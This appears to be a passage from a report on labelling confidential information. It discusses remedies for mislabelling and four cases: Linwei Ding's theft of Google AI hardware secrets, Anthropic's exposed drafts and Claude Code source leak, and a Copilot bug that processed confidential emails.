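Training helps when people have misunderstood the rules, as it did with the State Department's cable reviewers, but they were a small group doing one well-defined task. Executive Order 13526 already requires training that covers over-classification, every year for officials who make original classification decisions and every two years for staff who make derivative ones, and critics still call the problem rampant. Google also trained its employees when they joined and periodically afterwards, according to the indictment of Ding. An annual course can come months before someone picks a label, so a developer might get more from putting two or three examples of its own files beside each option in the menu.

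Having fewer classification levels may also help, but nobody seems to have compared error rates before and after the UK cut its levels in 2014. The US reduced the number of people who can make original classification decisions by 41% between 2004 and 2011. This makes it easier to train those who remain, but it doesn't address the tens of millions of derivative decisions that other staff make.

Requiring a written reason may deter staff from over-labelling, since it is awkward to explain why a cartoon is secret. US rules require a reason only for original decisions, which made up about 1 in 1,400 decisions in 2016. Asking for a reason every time would be worse, because people who label ten documents a day will soon paste in the same sentence. A developer should ask for reasons where one decision affects many files: when an owner sets the default for a project, when someone overrides a default,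 and when someone lowers a level.

The deadlines officials set for ending secrecy hint that the form itself influences their choices. In 2011, officials set secrecy to last ten years or less in 70% of original classification decisions, which the oversight office counted as progress. But ten years is also the default under the order when officials can't identify an earlier date and the information isn't sensitive enough to need longer. The figure may therefore reflect a sensible default more than careful thought about each document. If so, the practice would be easier to change, because defaults are much easier to change than habits.

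Penalties are the remedy most likely to backfire. If a company punishes staff for honestly marking a file too low, they will mark everything high, and anyone who notices a misplaced file will hesitate to report it. Penalties make more sense for deliberate acts, such as writing a script that marks every file Internal to get past a check. Rewards are a less familiar option. The US Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 lets agencies consider accurate classification when they award cash bonuses. It evidently did not end over-classification, but it is a weak test of rewards because it made them optional.

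Software that suggests a label currently attracts the most interest. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2025), a US advisory body, held meetings in 2024 on government pilots and commercial AI tools for classifying and declassifying information. The State Department's results are encouraging, but its software is used to decide whether to release 25-year-old cables, which is a different task from suggesting a label to an author who is still writing. A tired author may also accept a wrong suggestion that they would not have chosen unaided.

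A developer can test on its own staff whether suggested labels reduce mistakes. It would give suggestions to a random half of its authors, then have reviewers check the labels without knowing which half each document came from. If 10% of unaided labels are wrong and suggestions halve that rate, the company needs about 435 documents from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if a few authors wrote most of the documents, because people repeat their own mistakes. If two reviewers each spent three minutes on every document, checking all 870 would take about 87 hours in total, which is worth spending to avoid rolling out a tool that makes labels worse.

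### Linwei Ding and Google's AI hardware

These remedies would have done little to stop someone who meant to steal. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was setting up a company in China and telling investors he could build a similar machine.

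A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge left the theft counts in place but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to a year minus one day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026), and he is appealing. The judge had earlier found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026), so in RAND's terms the proven threat was an insider rather than a state.

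The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), says that Google logged employees' file transfers, used DLP software, and limited access to the trade secrets to staff whose work related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence replied that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the labelling system was incoherent.

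The clearest technical failure was in keeping labels attached. Eslinger (2026) reported that a Google security manager testified that Ding's way of copying removed information identifying the material as Google's. A label in the original file would have been lost too unless the operating system had tracked the copies, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at SL4.

Better labels might have reduced what Ding could take. His job was to write software for graphics processors (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, but two of the four counts in the original indictment concerned the design of Google's own chips. A separate compartment for chip design might have kept him from seeing those files. However, according to the indictment, his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, so Google might well have given him access to the compartment. He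 could also have taken everything he needed for his own work, however it was labelled.

Google had a chance to catch Ding sooner. His first upload was on 21 May 2022, and investigators discovered the series more than 19 months later, after 29 December 2023. Google had noticed some different uploads in early December. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his past network activity and found the rest only after it learned about his Chinese company.

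By then he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The Justice Department says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the interview. If someone had searched the old logs on 8 December, Google might have been able to lock the account before he downloaded the files. A developer's incident plan should therefore call for checking all of a person's earlier transfers when one looks suspicious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how attackers might obtain algorithmic insights, and the experts rated weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

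The trial also gives companies a legal reason to label well. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so unmarked documents, and cartoons marked Confidential, gave the defence grounds to argue that Google hadn't. The jury still convicted Ding on every count, which suggests that labelling doesn't have to be perfect. But his lawyers say that jurors did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). Jurors could have rejected an item for reasons unrelated to its label, such as its appearance in a patent.

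### Anthropic's unpublished files

In March 2026, people outside Anthropic could read its unpublished drafts without logging in. The company kept its website content in a publishing system that made every upload public unless someone set it to private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished items were available to anyone who knew how to request them from the system.

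Many of the files were old banners and logos. Others were about a private retreat for chief executives and an unreleased model, described in the documents as the most capable Anthropic had trained. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its content management system. It said the drafts didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It closed off the files after Fortune magazine, which had found the problem, contacted the company.

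The failure happened when the items were created. The public or private setting was in effect the label, and it wrongly defaulted to public. Writing "Restricted" at the top of a draft would have made no difference, because the system was not set up to check for it. A private default would have prevented the exposure, but it would have added a step for each item the company wanted to publish.

Staff can easily under-label draft announcements because they are thinking about the day the announcement becomes public. But a draft about an unreleased model is worth most to a competitor in the weeks before that day. Storing it among thousands of harmless logos makes a mistake more likely, since staff who upload logos all week have little reason to check a privacy setting. Nolan points out that AI coding tools also make such collections much easier to find and search, so a company can rely less on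 their going unnoticed.

### The source code of Claude Code

Five days after the report on the drafts, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. About 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files went out with a release. Anthropic confirmed the leak. Apple made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store website, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code.

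The code's label, if it had one, isn't public. The step that failed was probably inheritance, in which something made from labelled files takes on their label. A release package is made from source files, but people treat it as Public because the product is. Under the high-water mark rule, it should have the highest level of anything inside it until someone has checked the contents. A correct label on each source file would have prevented the leak only if the release software had read the labels and refused to publish a package that contained anything above Public. That check is simple to automate, and it doesn't depend on staff remembering to do it on the evening of a launch.

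### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for office workers, processed emails that customers had correctly labelled confidential, even though they had set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop it. A "code issue" let the assistant pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to an advisory quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders, including the inbox, seem to have been unaffected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that a sent message may include the thread it replied to.

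Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 13 days later, on 3 February. According to The Stack, Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of issuing its first alert. The Stack puts the whole episode at 28 days, so rolling out the fix took about as long as recognising the problem.

The harm may have been small. Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (Turner, *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*). GMX reported that the National Health Service in England, whose support site listed the fault, said the content stayed with the people who had written it and no patient information was exposed. But Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within customers' organisations.

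The labels were already correct, so better labelling could not have prevented this, but testing could have caught it. A security team can put a dummy message with a confidential label in every folder, ask the assistant about each one, and repeat the test after every software update. A team that had tested only the inbox would have wrongly concluded that the policy worked.

An AI assistant can also expose files when it works as designed. In December 2026 a TikTok video joked that Copilot had leaked a company's layoff plans. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts say this is often far too much, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). Before such tools, a carelessly shared file was fairly safe because few people would find it by chance. Now an employee can find it by asking about its subject. Ding's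 lawyers alleged that 160,000 people could open many of Google's sensitive documents, and an assistant makes access that broad a practical problem rather than a theoretical one.

### Which step failed

These four cases can't show how often each step fails. They became public because prosecutors, journalists or customers noticed them. Companies rarely announce a mislabelled file that did no harm, and undetected thefts are missing too. None of the four involved model weights, so they are better evidence about documents and code than about weights.

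| Step | Case | What went wrong | Would a correct label have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Anthropic's unpublished files | The publishing system made uploads public by default | Yes, if the label was the system's own privacy setting |
| Attachment | Ding | Copying removed information that identified the material as Google's | Probably not, but a mark that survived copying might have raised an earlier alarm |
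| Inheritance | Claude Code | Internal source code went out with a public release | Only if the release software checked labels |
| Enforcement | Copilot | The assistant processed emails despite their labels | No, the labels were already correct |
| Human choice | Ding | An employee with authorised access decided to steal | No, though narrower compartments might have limited what he took |
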